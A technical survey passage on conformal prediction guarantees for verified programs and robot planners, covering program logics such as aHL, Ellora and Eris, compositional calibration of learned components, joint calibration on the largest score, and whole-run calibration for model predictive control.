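Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*, study a setting where fresh calibration data is worth using. A company sets stock levels along a supply chain one after another, and calibrates each level only on the demand scenarios that all earlier levels could satisfy. They give each stage its own block of calibration data. Conditional on the earlier blocks, a new scenario that has passed every earlier stage passes the next with at least the target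 probability, so two stages at 90% give at least 81% coverage overall. Reusing the data can break this guarantee. In one of their examples, with 40 calibration cases and two stages at 50%, the true coverage is 10/41, slightly below the target of 1/4. If the company also refits its model to the old cases between stages, coverage can fall much further. However, the guarantee is for a single scenario checked at every stage, not for a world that reacts to the stock levels.

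### Where the closed loop has no fresh draw

Step 2 of the derivation assumes that (x, y) comes from P whatever state the program is in. This assumption fails for the robot's next image because the robot's earlier actions affect it. Good(D) limits the miss rate only under P. If the robot drives into night-like conditions half the time, for example by choosing the unlit side of the corridor, the miss rate becomes 0.5 × 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.45, or about 23%, even though Good(D) is still true at the 5% level.

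The corridor case differs from Sparse Vector, where the user's questions can be arbitrarily adversarial because the program supplies the noise. In the corridor, the "noise" is human behaviour, which the robot affects.

The logic can represent the corridor in two ways, but neither lets the prover establish coverage when people react to the robot. Modeling the corridor as a draw from the fixed distribution P assumes that people ignore the robot. An external procedure, which is how Barthe and colleagues model the user's questions, may react to the program in any way, but the prover knows only the type of its return value and so can conclude nothing about coverage. The proof would need a premise that limits the miss rate from every state the robot can reach. For continuous states, that is coverage conditional on the exact input, which nobody can guarantee without further assumptions.

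### Charge once for the whole run

An engineer can avoid the step-by-step premise by bounding the probability of any miss during the run as a single quantity. The good event is that every prediction set used in the run contains the truth. Let a proof-only variable ok start as true and become false at the first miss. The argument needs two judgements about the same program:

⊢_β run : Φ ⟹ ok

⊢_0 run : Φ ⟹ (if ok, then the robot has touched nobody)

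The rule for combining postconditions adds the indices β and 0, and weakening then gives ⊢_β run : Φ ⟹ the robot has touched nobody. So the good-event rule requires no extension of aHL.

Only the judgement about ok involves statistics. It can come from a conformal guarantee for whole runs, with one score per run, which holds however strongly the steps depend on one another. The operator can calibrate on the 1,000 runs at the full 5%, without dividing the allowance by 50.

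The `run` command has to include every random choice that the guarantee averages over. These choices include the number and position of the people at the start and, if the guarantee is marginal, the draw of the calibration runs. The precondition Φ may fix only what was the same in every recorded run, such as the robot's place at the entrance. If Φ also allowed the proof to start from a state with six people at the far door, β would have to be correct for that particular crowd. To start from a state that already contains the threshold, the operator needs the calibration-conditional version, with a precondition like Good(D) for whole runs. β also has to describe runs under the controller that will drive the robot.

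The judgement with index 0 is ordinary program verification, in which people may do anything that keeps ok true. For the robot, the central step relies on the safety margin of b + q metres around each predicted position. The proof need not consider what happens in a run after its first miss, because β already accounts for that run.

A judgement with index 0 allows no exceptions. If a person can walk up to a stationary robot, then in some states no move keeps the required distance, and the judgement is false even when every prediction set is correct. More calibration data cannot fix this. The engineer has to change the requirement, for instance to "the robot touches nobody while it is moving", or state an assumption about how people walk.

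### Logics that can average

Some program logics can use marginal coverage directly, because their assertions concern probabilities or expected values and not only single states. Barthe, Espitau and colleagues (2018), in *An Assertion-Based Program Logic for Probabilistic Programs*, present one called Ellora. Its preconditions and postconditions describe the whole probability distribution over states. For a program that draws D and then (x, y), marginal coverage is simply the postcondition

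Pr[y ∉ C_D(x)] ≤ α,

with the average over D built in. Ellora lets a prover bring in such facts as theorems of probability theory, and fifty of them add up to the 50/1001 that aHL could not reach.

Ellora also prevents the mistake about day and night. Its rule for conditionals splits the distribution into two parts that keep their original weights. The night part has weight 0.1, and the misses within it have weight 0.045. The bound "misses have weight at most 0.05" still holds for the night part, but it doesn't imply a 5% miss rate at night because that part's total weight is only 0.1. The Ellora paper proves that every aHL derivation carries over into Ellora, so a proof can use aHL's simpler rules where they suffice. Ellora covers only discrete distributions, although the paper reports no known obstacle to extending it. This restriction matters little for conformal prediction, since the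 lower bound on coverage holds even when scores are tied.

In *Error Credits* (2024), the logic is called Eris, and the failure allowance is a resource that the proof holds and spends. When the program draws a random value, the prover may divide the allowance unequally among the possible outcomes, provided that the average does not exceed what was there before. An outcome that receives a full credit of 1 needs no further proof. Marginal coverage then works as follows:

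1. Before calibration, the proof holds a credit of α.
2. After the draw of D, it holds r(D), the realised miss rate for that calibration set. The average of r(D) is at most α, so the rule permits this.
3. After the draw of (x, y), it holds 1 if the prediction set misses and 0 otherwise. The average of that is r(D).

The day and night example has the same form. A credit of 0.0495 becomes 0.005 by day and 0.45 by night. A robot that does not move at night can save the 0.45 for later.

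Weakest pre-expectation calculi do this calculation backwards, starting from a function that is 1 on failure and 0 on success and computing its expected value before each command. That value is r(D) before the last draw and at most α before calibration.

Tools built on the plain union bound lack this freedom. In *Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability*, Smith, Hsu and Albarghouthi (2018) automate proofs much like those of aHL by searching for suitable sampling axioms and passing the remaining logic to a standard solver. Each axiom must hold for all values of the other program variables, and marginal coverage does not meet this condition. The failure probabilities in their proofs may depend only on variables that no random draw affects, so r(D) is not allowed. The union bound also loses precision. The probability that two fair coin flips are not both heads is 0.75, but Smith and colleagues note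 that their method cannot prove a bound below 1 unless the user merges the two flips into one draw.

The more expressive logics solve the problem of averaging but not that of feedback. An engineer would have to add the data distribution P to the language as something a program can draw from, and state marginal coverage as an assumption about P. By writing a program that draws (x, y) from P, the engineer then assumes that the new pair is exchangeable with the calibration data. If the robot's actions change the distribution, the program is an incorrect model of the world, and no choice of logic will reveal the error.

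### Loops of random length

The operator's run suits the loop rule because it has exactly 50 steps, but a robot that drives until it reaches the far end has no limit on its steps. The aHL rule applies to a loop that may exceed k passes only if the probability of exceeding them is at most k·β, the index already in the proof.

Another gap is that validity in aHL concerns only the program's final states. A run that touches someone and then never finishes has no final state, so it doesn't count as a failure. A time limit solves both problems. The robot stops after at most k steps, and the bound on failure probability includes all k steps even if the robot takes fewer.

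If the draws are fresh and Good(D) is true, the probability that a loop with no step limit ever misses is at most α times the expected number of steps, because each step that runs misses with probability at most α. With α = 0.001 and ten steps on average, this bound is 0.01. An aHL proof gives a weaker bound because it has to choose a cut-off k and add the probability that the loop runs longer. If we know only the average, Markov's inequality limits that probability to 10/k, and the best choice, k = 100, gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If we also know that the loop stops with probability 0.1 at each step, k = 44 gives about 0.054. For this loop, a proof in Eris can establish the 0.01 bound. It holds a credit of 10α at the top of the loop, spends α on the possible miss, and needs the full 10α again only in the 90% of cases where the loop continues.

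This saving depends on Good(D). With marginal coverage alone, the probability that step t happens and misses is at most α, and the prover cannot multiply this bound by the probability of reaching step t. A low threshold causes more misses and may also lengthen or shorten the robot's route, so misses can be correlated with the length of the run.

For a loop with no useful limit on its number of steps, the operator can shrink the allowances so that their sum stays finite. Ellora's rule for arbitrary loops accepts invariants of the form "the probability of a miss so far is at most this number". An allowance of 0.05/(t(t+1)) at step t adds up to 0.05 over infinitely many steps. By step 50 the allowance is about 0.00002, and a finite marginal threshold at that level requires about 51,000 calibration examples, so this approach is more theoretical than practical. Long-run coverage can also provide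 a loop invariant, but it limits how often misses happen, not the chance that any happen.

### What software can check about the assumptions

Every judgement about coverage depends on facts about the data that program analysis cannot establish, but the analysis can check that the programmer has stated them. *StatWhy* (Kawamoto, Kobayashi and Suenaga, CAV 2025) does this for hypothesis tests. It builds on Belief Hoare Logic, a program logic with an operator for beliefs justified by a test. A typical postcondition is "by test A on data set y, we believe the hypothesis with a p-value of at most 0.05". The precondition lists what the test requires, such as a normally distributed population.

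The programmer writes these conditions as annotations in OCaml code, and StatWhy checks that none is missing. StatWhy also records every test the program runs. In one example, the program tests the same hypothesis on two data sets and reports the smaller p-value. Verification fails because StatWhy has recorded two tests, so the program should report the sum of the two p-values. In experiments, each program with up to ten hypotheses took about nine seconds to verify.

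StatWhy leaves it to the analyst to judge whether the population is normal, and it does not check that the code of the test itself is correct. It doesn't cover conformal prediction either, and Kawamoto and colleagues list interval estimation as future work. But the approach would transfer well. A calibration routine could require annotations stating that the calibration data were not used in training, that the programmer fixed α before looking at the scores, and that new data are exchangeable with the calibration data. A record of calibrations would reveal the conformal version of reporting the smaller p-value. If an engineer tries three score functions on the same data and keeps the one with the smallest sets, the guarantee can fail with probability up to 3δ, not δ.

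The coverage theorem is still mostly proved on paper. As of October 2026, arXiv seems to have no complete machine-checked proof of it, though the library of a proof assistant may contain one. Two papers from that month have partial formalizations in the proof assistant Lean. Yang and colleagues verify a deterministic core of their theory, with exchangeability and the chain rule for probabilities as explicit hypotheses. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026), on conformal prediction after a change of policy, has machine-checked versions of several lemmas for distributions with finitely many outcomes, but takes its central coverage inequality from the literature. The basic rank argument is only a paragraph long, so a complete formalization is probably missing more for lack of demand than because it is difficult. Without a machine-checked proof, a verified program that relies on conformal prediction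 has to assume the coverage theorem as an axiom.

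## Combine several learned components in one pass

At the first control step of a crossing, the robot has not yet moved, so its actions have not affected the image. If the corridor has not changed since the recordings, the first steps of the operator's 1,000 runs are exchangeable with the first step of the next run, and each learned component can have its own conformal guarantee. But the planner uses both the detector's current positions and the motion predictor's forecasts, so both prediction sets have to contain the true values. Ordinary code then processes these sets further. The same problem arises in software that never acts, such as a program that searches a photo archive with an object detector.

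### Running the program on sets

Ramalingam, Park and Bastani (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction*, make every learned component return a prediction set and run the rest of the program on sets. They use abstract interpretation, a standard program-analysis technique that replaces each exact value with an abstract value, a compact description of all the values that might occur at that point. Every operation gets a counterpart that works on these descriptions and must cover every result the original could produce. For example, adding "between 3 and 6" to "between 1 and 2" gives "between 4 and 8".

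An object detector needs such descriptions because it returns a list of objects, each with a category and a position. Its prediction set is therefore a set of lists, usually an infinite one. Ramalingam and colleagues over-approximate this set with a single list. Each entry has a set of possible categories, an interval for each coordinate, and a flag that marks the object as definitely or only possibly present.

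Their example program counts the people within 300 pixels of the left edge of an image. There are two, but the detector overlooks one, so the plain program returns 1. The conformal version works as follows:

1. Run the program on the detector's prediction set. One person is definitely within 300 pixels and two more are possibly there, so the count is between 1 and 3.
2. Calibrate the count directly. The true objects in the calibration images are on record, so the true counts are too. The score is the difference between the true count and the plain program's count. If the threshold is 1, the set for the new image is 0 to 2.
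3. Intersect the two sets. The count is between 1 and 2, which is narrower than either set and still contains the true answer.

The proof separates probability from program analysis, as the good-event rule does. If the detector's set contains the truth, the result of step 1 must contain the true count, because every operation covers all its possible results. The intersection relies on both calibrated sets, so their error allowances add. A total allowance of 0.05 could be split evenly, with 0.025 each for the detector and the count.

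Ramalingam and colleagues state their theorem in terms of marginal coverage, but in their experiments they use a stronger variant from Vovk and others. This variant gives calibration-conditional coverage, which fits the union-bound argument better.

Abstract values lose information about how quantities are related. If x is between 3 and 5, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2, although it is always 0. Direct calibration avoids this, but it needs an informative score for the program's output. For a yes/no output, the score can only record whether the plain answer was right, so if that answer is wrong in more than about 5% of calibration cases, the 95% set is "yes or no" for every input.

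Some learned components take the output of others as input, as the robot's motion predictor does with positions from the detector. Ramalingam and colleagues run the second neural network on the first component's plain output, both for calibration examples and for new inputs, and calibrate it by comparing its results with the truth. They don't pass a whole set of positions through the network because that requires an abstract counterpart of it, which is usually unavailable. Calibrated this way, the predictor's threshold allows for the detector's errors. It would not if the predictor were calibrated on hand-labelled positions, which are cleaner than the inputs it receives in operation.

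### Splitting the allowance, branches and loops

For an operation with k uncertain arguments, the rule is

α ≥ α₀ + α₁ + … + α_k,

where α is the allowance for the result, α₀ pays for direct calibration at that point and α_i pays for the i-th argument. One option is an equal split, with α/(1+k) for each. Ramalingam and colleagues recommend giving more to the predictors that are less conservative, and say that it usually suffices to tune the balance between direct calibration and everything else.

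Splitting the allowance equally at every operation would increase the number of calibration images the detector needs. The counting program has three operations after the detector: it filters the list, replaces each remaining object with a 1, and adds up the ones. Halving the allowance at each operation leaves the detector α/8. For α = 0.05 this is 0.00625, which requires at least 159 calibration images for a finite threshold, compared with 19 at the full α. Calibrating directly only at the final count leaves the detector 0.025, which requires at least 39 images.

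If an uncertain value could make a branch condition either true or false, the analysis runs both branches and merges the results. Ramalingam and colleagues illustrate this with a loop that reads images of digits until it finds one greater than 5. The true digits are 3 and 9, so the right answer is 9. Suppose the prediction set for the first digit is 3 to 6, so the loop may stop there or continue. If it continues, the set for the second digit is 8 to 9, and merging the two possibilities gives 3 to 9. The merged set contains the right answer, but also 7, which neither path can produce.

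The first pass gets an error allowance of α/2, the second α/4, and so on. Like the shrinking allowances for loops without a step limit, these soon become too small to be practical. For α = 0.05, the tenth pass needs 20,479 calibration examples. If the engineer knows there are at most ten passes, splitting α equally requires only 199 examples for each.

Later passes also have fewer calibration examples, because an example can help calibrate a pass only if the program would reach that pass when run on the true digits. In the illustration, one calibration list begins with a 7 and leaves the loop after one pass, so only the other list, which begins with a 4, is available for the second. This selection is sound because it uses the true path, so the remaining examples have the same distribution as new inputs whose true path reaches that pass.

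The loop in this example is not a closed loop, because nothing the program predicts can change the next image.

Ramalingam and colleagues tested the method on programs that process lists of handwritten digits from MNIST, with some images altered to make them harder. They also tested it on programs that query MS-COCO photographs, for example to select the people within a certain distance of a car. On the digits, the compositional sets reached the target coverage, and intersecting them with directly calibrated sets gave the smallest sets on average. Over-approximating with intervals instead of calculating exactly with sets of digits made the final sets only slightly larger in most settings, though these programs were fairly short. Ramalingam and colleagues conclude from the MS-COCO experiments that the approach extends to realistic object detection.

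### Later uses in program synthesis and LLM agents

Program synthesis tools use the same idea to work out which program a user wants. They ask the user for the right output on selected inputs and discard every candidate program that disagrees. If the candidates contain neural networks, one wrong prediction can eliminate the right program. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) presents SmartLabel, which evaluates candidates using prediction sets to allow for such errors. The paper reports that SmartLabel identified the intended program in 98% of its benchmarks, compared with at most 65% for earlier techniques. These figures don't measure the coverage of the prediction sets.

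*QUASAR* (Mell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies prediction sets to programs written by large language models (LLMs). An LLM agent can solve a task by writing a short program that calls external tools, including other models. For example, to decide whether a picture shows an alcoholic drink, the program calls one model to find the drinks and then queries a model about whether each one is alcoholic. Conformal prediction may give the set {yes, no} for one drink, but if it gives {yes} for any other, the final answer is still {yes}.

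Ordinary Python cannot continue past an if statement when the prediction set for its condition contains both true and false. The Quasar language separates external calls from the program's internal logic, so its interpreter can follow both branches. The LLM writes in a restricted subset of Python, which a compiler translates into Quasar. This restriction had little effect on accuracy. On GQA, a set of questions about images, the programs answered 71.4% of questions correctly, compared with 71.8% for unrestricted Python. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents, accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 64.5% for unrestricted Python.

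Following both branches is harmless if they only compute or look things up. But if one branch sends an email, running both sends it even when the true condition selects the other branch. Some actions also can't be combined, since a robot cannot turn left and right at once. A program that acts must therefore choose a single action that is acceptable for every value in the set, as the robot's planner does when it adds the conformal threshold to its safety distance.

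### One threshold for the largest score

Splitting the allowance is one way to make all the prediction sets correct at once. The alternative is to calibrate on the largest score. For each calibration example, run every component, compute the scores s₁, …, s_K against the true outputs, and keep only the largest, s_max. Then compute a single threshold q from these largest scores at the full level α. All the scores are at or below q exactly when the largest one is, so

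Pr[every set contains the truth] = Pr[s_max ≤ q] ≥ 1 − α.

The rank argument also applies to the largest scores, regardless of how the components' errors depend on one another. Abstract interpretation can then propagate the sets through the program with no further loss of probability. The construction also works for scores from successive time steps.

The scores must be comparable, because otherwise the component with the largest scores sets the threshold for the others. Suppose the robot's detector is typically off by 0.1 m and its motion predictor by 0.3 m. The engineer can divide each error by its typical size before taking the maximum. A threshold of 1.5 then gives the detector a radius of 0.15 m and the predictor a radius of 0.45 m. The typical sizes have to come from separate data, such as the training set, because choosing them on the calibration data would break the guarantee.

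Calibrating on the largest score tightens the sets more, relative to an equal split, when the components' misses overlap more. With five components and a total allowance of 10%, an equal split gives each component 2%. If the misses are independent and the scores equally scaled, calibrating on the largest score gives each component about 2.09%, which is hardly better. If all five components miss on the same difficult inputs, each can have a threshold close to its 10% level.

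The saving in calibration data does not depend on overlap. The table assumes ten components and a total allowance of 0.05. For 95% confidence, the split version has to divide δ by ten as well, because the calibration draw can be unlucky for any of the ten thresholds.

| | Split the allowance equally | Calibrate on the largest score |
|---|---|---|
| Each calibration example must include | The true output of one component | The true outputs of all ten for the same input |
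| Examples for a finite marginal threshold | 199 per component | 19 |
| Examples for 95% confidence | 1,058 per component | 59 |

Mell and colleagues also calibrate jointly in Quasar. They use one parameter to rescale all the thresholds together and calibrate it for a target error of 10%. Separate calibration would be impractical there because the LLM writes a new program for each question. However, the guarantee holds only on average over questions and programs, so it doesn't bound the error of any particular program.

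### What the PASC experiment measures

Kotte proves the largest-score guarantee for pipelines under the name PASC and tests it on text. The first of three models finds names in a sentence, the second links each name to an entry in a knowledge base, and the third assigns a type such as "person" or "organisation". Kotte calibrated on 1,000 samples of news text and tested on 500, with these results for joint coverage:

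| Target | Separate thresholds, no split | Allowance split equally | Largest score (PASC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.5% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| 80% | 65.7% | 88.7% | 76.6% |

The proof is correct, but the experiment does not test the theorem's guarantee. The theorem requires scores that compare the true outputs with the model's predictions. In Kotte's implementation, the name-finding score is one minus the probability of the predicted label, the linking score uses the top-ranked entry, and the typing score uses the most probable type. None of these involves the true answer, so a sentence counts as covered when all three models are confident enough, even if their predictions are wrong.

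The 96.4% is therefore the share of sentences on which the models' lowest confidence was above a cut-off, not the probability that the prediction sets contain the right names, entries and types. The reported set sizes are consistent with this reading, since all three methods had the same average set size, 1.083, while their "coverage" differed by ten percentage points. Kotte also reports 100% joint coverage on text from Twitter and Wikipedia after calibration on news, but coverage computed from these scores could reach 100% even if many answers were wrong.

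The results don't match the theorem well, even if it is read only as a claim about confidence scores. At the 80% target, PASC fell 3.4 points short. Kotte attributes its weaker performance there to a flatter distribution of scores, but the theorem holds for every distribution. At the 90% target, the theorem caps average coverage at about 90.1% when no scores tie, but PASC reached 96.4%. Ties could explain that excess but not the shortfall at 80%.

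A more likely reason for the shortfall is that the calibration and test data are not exchangeable. Kotte pooled the name-finding scores from both sets and redrew the split at random 200 times. At a 95% target, coverage averaged 95.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The original split gave 90.6%, more than three standard deviations lower. Kotte treats the average as confirmation that the implementation is valid. It does suggest that the code computes the threshold correctly, but redrawing the split at random makes any data exchangeable, so the average cannot show that the original calibration and test sets were.

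PASC is a single-author preprint from May 2026, and its numbers shouldn't be taken as evidence that the largest-score method outperforms splitting. The reasons to use the method are its short proof and the smaller calibration sets it needs. A fair experiment would compute every score from the true labels and draw the calibration and test sentences at random from one pool.

### The largest threshold is not the threshold of the largest score

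Calibrating each component separately at level α and then using the largest threshold for all of them does not guarantee joint coverage of 1 − α, even though most components get a higher threshold than they need. An invented example with 19 calibration cases and α = 0.10 shows this. Each component's threshold is its 18th smallest score, or second largest.

| Case | Detector score | Predictor score | Larger of the two |
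|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The other 15 | at most 0.3 | at most 0.3 | at most 0.3 |

The detector's threshold is 0.5 and the predictor's is 0.4, so the shortcut uses 0.5. The threshold for joint coverage is 0.8, the second-largest value in the last column. With a threshold of 0.5, at least one component misses in each of cases A and B, but the 90% rule allows only one such case.

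The mistake can only make the sets too small. In every case, the larger of the two scores is at least as high as the detector's score, so its 18th smallest value is at least as high as the detector's. The same holds for the predictor. The threshold computed from the larger scores is therefore never below either component's own threshold.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues may have made this mistake in their study with five quadcopters. They compute a threshold for each agent at α = 0.1 and use the largest, which guarantees 90% coverage for each agent. Unless they had already divided the error level among the agents, the union bound guarantees only 50% coverage for all five (1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5). Calibrating each agent at α = 0.02, or calibrating once on the largest of the five scores, would give the intended 90%.

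### When a component changes

Splitting the allowance lets the operator replace one component without recalibrating the others. If the operator installs a new motion predictor, only the predictor needs a new threshold, and the detector's guarantee still holds. With calibration on the largest score, the engineers have to recalibrate whenever any component changes, because the new component alters the distribution of the maximum. This takes little work if the operator has kept the recordings and the true outputs, since the engineers can run the new component on the recordings and recompute the largest scores. But if they chose the new component because it did well on those recordings, they need new ones.

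The modularity of splitting also has limits. A new detector changes the positions that the motion predictor receives, so the predictor also needs recalibration, even if its code is unchanged. Only components that do not depend on the changed one, directly or indirectly, can keep their thresholds.

Ordinary code is easier to change when the detector is calibrated instead of the final count. If a user of the counting program wants to count people within 200 pixels instead of 300, the detector's threshold remains valid, and abstract interpretation gives the new count without new data. A directly calibrated count needs a new threshold, because its score depends on the whole program.

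Splitting also lets a supplier calibrate a component without knowing which program will use it, for instance by providing thresholds for several error levels. The supplier cannot do this with the largest score, because that score depends on the other components. But if the supplier calibrated a person detector on city streets, an operator who uses it in a warehouse still has to recalibrate it there.

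## Cover a whole run instead of each step

After its first control step, the robot has to predict again from a new position, and a safe run requires all fifty prediction sets to contain the truth. The number of steps makes this difficult even if the people in the corridor ignore the robot. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) explicitly assume that the robot's actions and path do not change the distribution of the other agents' trajectories. They consider this approximately true of a car that drives conservatively. Predicting people who react to the robot requires further methods, which also calibrate on whole runs.

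Under this assumption, the forecast errors depend only on the people, provided that the robot sees them equally well from wherever it stands. How the planner uses the forecasts doesn't affect these errors. Recordings of people walking are therefore enough for calibration, and the result holds for every planner.

### The run as the unit of calibration

The steps within a run are not exchangeable, so the operator has to calibrate on whole runs, with one score per run. The 1,000 recorded runs and the next one are exchangeable if corridor conditions stay the same and each crossing is independent of the others.

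How the operator records the runs can still make them dependent. If the 1,000 crossings come from only ten mornings, the same people may appear in a hundred crossings, and a crossing on an eleventh morning is not exchangeable with the recorded ones. Keeping one crossing per morning would restore exchangeability but leave only ten examples, too few for a finite threshold at the 5% level.

### Thresholds for fifty steps

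Let R_t be the forecast error at step t, taking the largest error if several people are in view. The direct method calibrates each step separately. For each step t, the operator collects R_t from the same set of recorded runs and computes a threshold at level α/T. The union bound then covers all T steps at level α. With T = 50 and α = 0.05, each step is calibrated at level 0.001, for which the operator's 1,000 runs are barely enough. The threshold for each step is then the largest error at that step in any run, so one recording of a person who trips at step 30 sets the radius for that step.

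Scoring whole runs takes far less data than scoring each step separately. Each run's score is its largest error, max(R₁, …, R₅₀), and the operator computes one threshold from these scores at the full level α. The argument is the same as for the largest score of several components. Nineteen runs are enough for a finite threshold. With 1,000 runs, the threshold is the 951st smallest score, so the 49 worst runs can have arbitrarily large errors without affecting the radius.

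As with components, the sets also shrink if misses overlap, for instance because a few erratic walkers cause them all. If misses at different steps were independent, the allowed miss rate per step would rise only from 0.001 to about 0.00103, and needing less data would be almost the only benefit.

Scaling matters even more for time steps than for components. Suppose the robot forecasts the entire run at the start, with typical errors of 0.1 m after one step and 2 m after fifty. Without scaling, the last steps determine the largest error, and the planner has to stay several metres away from a person even at step 1, when the forecast is typically off by only 0.1 m. If the operator divides each error by its typical size, a threshold of 2.5 gives a radius of 0.25 m at step 1 and 5 m at step 50. The typical sizes can also depend on the scene. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues, for example,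 describes training a neural network to estimate the size of the error for a given input.

Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, choose the scaling by optimisation. Their score is

R = max(w₁R₁, …, w_T R_T),

with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If C is the threshold for this score, the radius at step t is C/w_t. They split the calibration runs in two, find the weights that minimise the threshold on one part, and then run ordinary conformal prediction on the other part with those weights. With this split, poor weights make the sets larger but cannot break the guarantee.

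Since the weights add up to 1, the reciprocals of the radii add up to 1/C. Minimising C therefore maximises that sum, and shrinking a radius from 0.2 m to 0.1 m raises it ten times as much as shrinking one from 2 m to 1 m. This suits a planner for which near steps matter most, but an engineer who cares about distant steps would need another objective. Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on forecasts of pedestrian positions and of a fighter jet's altitude, and report much smaller regions than with separate thresholds at α/T.

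Copula methods model the dependence between steps directly. A copula is a function that combines the steps' separate error distributions into their joint distribution. With it, the engineer can choose a percentile for each step so that, with probability 1−α, every error stays below its percentile. *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Sun and Yu, 2022) proves a finite-sample guarantee for one such method and reports narrower, better-calibrated intervals than earlier techniques on four data sets.

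A copula describes how errors vary from run to run, so these methods still need exchangeable runs. They also need enough runs to estimate the joint distribution. Cleaveland and colleagues count the large amount of extra calibration data as a drawback. If the engineer assumes a particular family, such as a Gaussian copula, and doesn't recalibrate the result, the guarantee also depends on that family being right. The simplest version uses the same percentile at every step. This is equivalent to replacing each error with its percentile among errors at that step and using the largest percentile as the score for the whole run. The engineer can then calibrate that score on separate runs.

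The table gives the number of calibration runs for T = 50 and α = 0.05. With separate thresholds, 95% confidence also requires dividing the 5% chance of an unlucky calibration draw among them.

| Method | Runs for a finite marginal threshold | Runs for 95% confidence | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold per step | 999 | 6,905 | None |
| Largest scaled error | 19 | 59 | Typical error sizes, from training data |
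| Largest weighted error | 19 | 59 | Separate runs for choosing the weights |
| Largest percentile | 19 | 59 | Separate runs for estimating the percentiles |

### Planning again at every step

The controller of Lindemann and colleagues uses separate thresholds. It is a model predictive controller, which plans a whole sequence of actions, carries out only the first, and plans again after the next observation. Let Ŷ_{τ|t} be the forecast made at step t for step τ, and C_{τ|t} its threshold at level α/T. The safety requirement is c(x, Y) ≥ 0, where x is the robot's state, Y the positions of the people, and c changes by at most L times the distance that the people move. Every plan has to satisfy

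c(x_τ, Ŷ_{τ|t}) ≥ L · C_{τ|t}

for the steps it looks ahead. If c is the distance to the nearest person minus b, then L = 1, and this is the familiar rule of staying b + q metres from each predicted position.

Their open-loop theorem covers a robot that plans once, at the start, and follows that plan without taking new observations. If a plan for all T steps exists, the robot meets the requirement throughout the run with probability at least 1−α. The proof uses the T forecasts made at step 0. The prediction regions for distant steps may be so large that no plan exists, as happened in their simulation of a car at an intersection.

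The closed-loop theorem gives the same bound for a robot that replans at every step. Calibrating only the forecasts from step 0 no longer suffices, because the robot relies on new forecasts with different errors. But the robot carries out only the first action of each plan, so its actual position at step t+1 has to be safe only with respect to the forecast made at step t. The proof therefore applies the union bound only to the T one-step-ahead forecasts, although longer forecasts still influence the route.

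The theorem also assumes that the planner finds a valid plan at every step, which nobody can check in advance. A new forecast can place a person across the route that the previous plan relied on. Without the assumption, the argument still bounds the probability that the planner always finds a plan and the robot violates the requirement, but not the failure rate among runs in which the planner never gets stuck. With a bound of 0.05, if the planner got stuck in 40% of runs, the failure rate in the other 60% could be as high as 0.05/0.6, or about 8%. A complete proof has to add the probability of getting stuck to the bound, or show that the robot's fallback, such as stopping, is safe.

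*Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas, 2024) removes most of this assumption by letting the planner keep using old forecasts. A planned position for step τ is acceptable if it is far enough from at least one of the predictions made so far for step τ. The rest of the previous plan therefore remains acceptable, so if a plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step.

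This planner needs coverage of every forecast made at every step, because it chooses which forecast to rely on after seeing them. A 50-step run has 50 × 51/2 = 1,275 forecasts, one for each pair of a forecasting step and a later target step. Splitting the allowed failure probability of 0.05 equally among them would require at least 25,499 calibration runs for the thresholds to be finite. A whole-run score instead divides each forecast's error by the largest error for the same pair in the training data, then takes the largest result in the run. With this score, the minimum is again 19 calibration runs.

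Lindemann and colleagues tested their regions on simulated pedestrians, with T = 20, α = 0.05 and 2,000 calibration runs. In 498 of 500 test runs, all the regions computed at step 0 contained the true positions. The guarantee allows misses in 5% of runs, but only 0.4% had one, which suggests that misses at different steps tend to occur in the same runs and that the union bound is very conservative. Planning again at every step improved the average control objective, which mainly measures speed, from 414 to 367.1 (lower is better).

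In Lindemann and colleagues' intersection simulation, the car violated the requirement in 1 of 100 runs, but the set-up departed from the theorem in several ways. The runs had 60 steps, but they calculated the thresholds for 30 because they had only 1,500 calibration runs. With those thresholds, the union bound over 60 steps allows a failure probability of 0.10 instead of 0.05. They also applied the smallest threshold from any step to all forecasts the same distance ahead, and let the planner relax the safety constraint when it found no plan. One failure in 100 is compatible with a true rate below 5%, but the theorem does not guarantee that rate for this controller.

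### Reallocating unspent risk

A robot that has spent ten steps far from anyone has run almost no risk, yet an equal split charges it 0.001 for each of them. Wang and Ning (2025), in *Conformal Prediction in The Loop*, re-estimate the risk of each step once the robot's position is known, and give the remainder to later steps. They call this feedback-based conformal prediction. It works as follows:

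1. Split the calibration runs into two parts. The first provides the thresholds for planning, and the second, with L runs, serves to re-estimate risk.
2. At step τ, take the robot's actual position and the forecast of the people's positions made one step earlier. Add to this forecast the corresponding error from each of the L runs. This gives L hypothetical positions for the people.
3. Count the cases in which the robot would have violated the safety requirement. If there are B of them, charge β_τ = (1 + B)/(1 + L) for this step.
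4. Divide α minus all the charges so far among the remaining steps, and compute new thresholds at the resulting levels.

The planner must count each step's allowed risk toward the run's total, whether or not the robot touched someone. If it dropped the risk from each step completed without contact and allowed another 0.05 for the next, a fifty-step run could fail with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

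The method must count a risk of at least 1/(1 + L) for each step, where L is the number of runs in the second part. With 500 of the 1,000 runs in the second part, that minimum would be about 0.002, twice the risk per step under an equal split. For T = 50 and α = 0.05, the method can count less risk than an equal split only if the second part has more than 999 runs, and it needs another 999 in the first part to start from an equal split. Wang and Ning say their main limitation is the need for more data. They used 2,000 and 8,000 runs, with T = 20.

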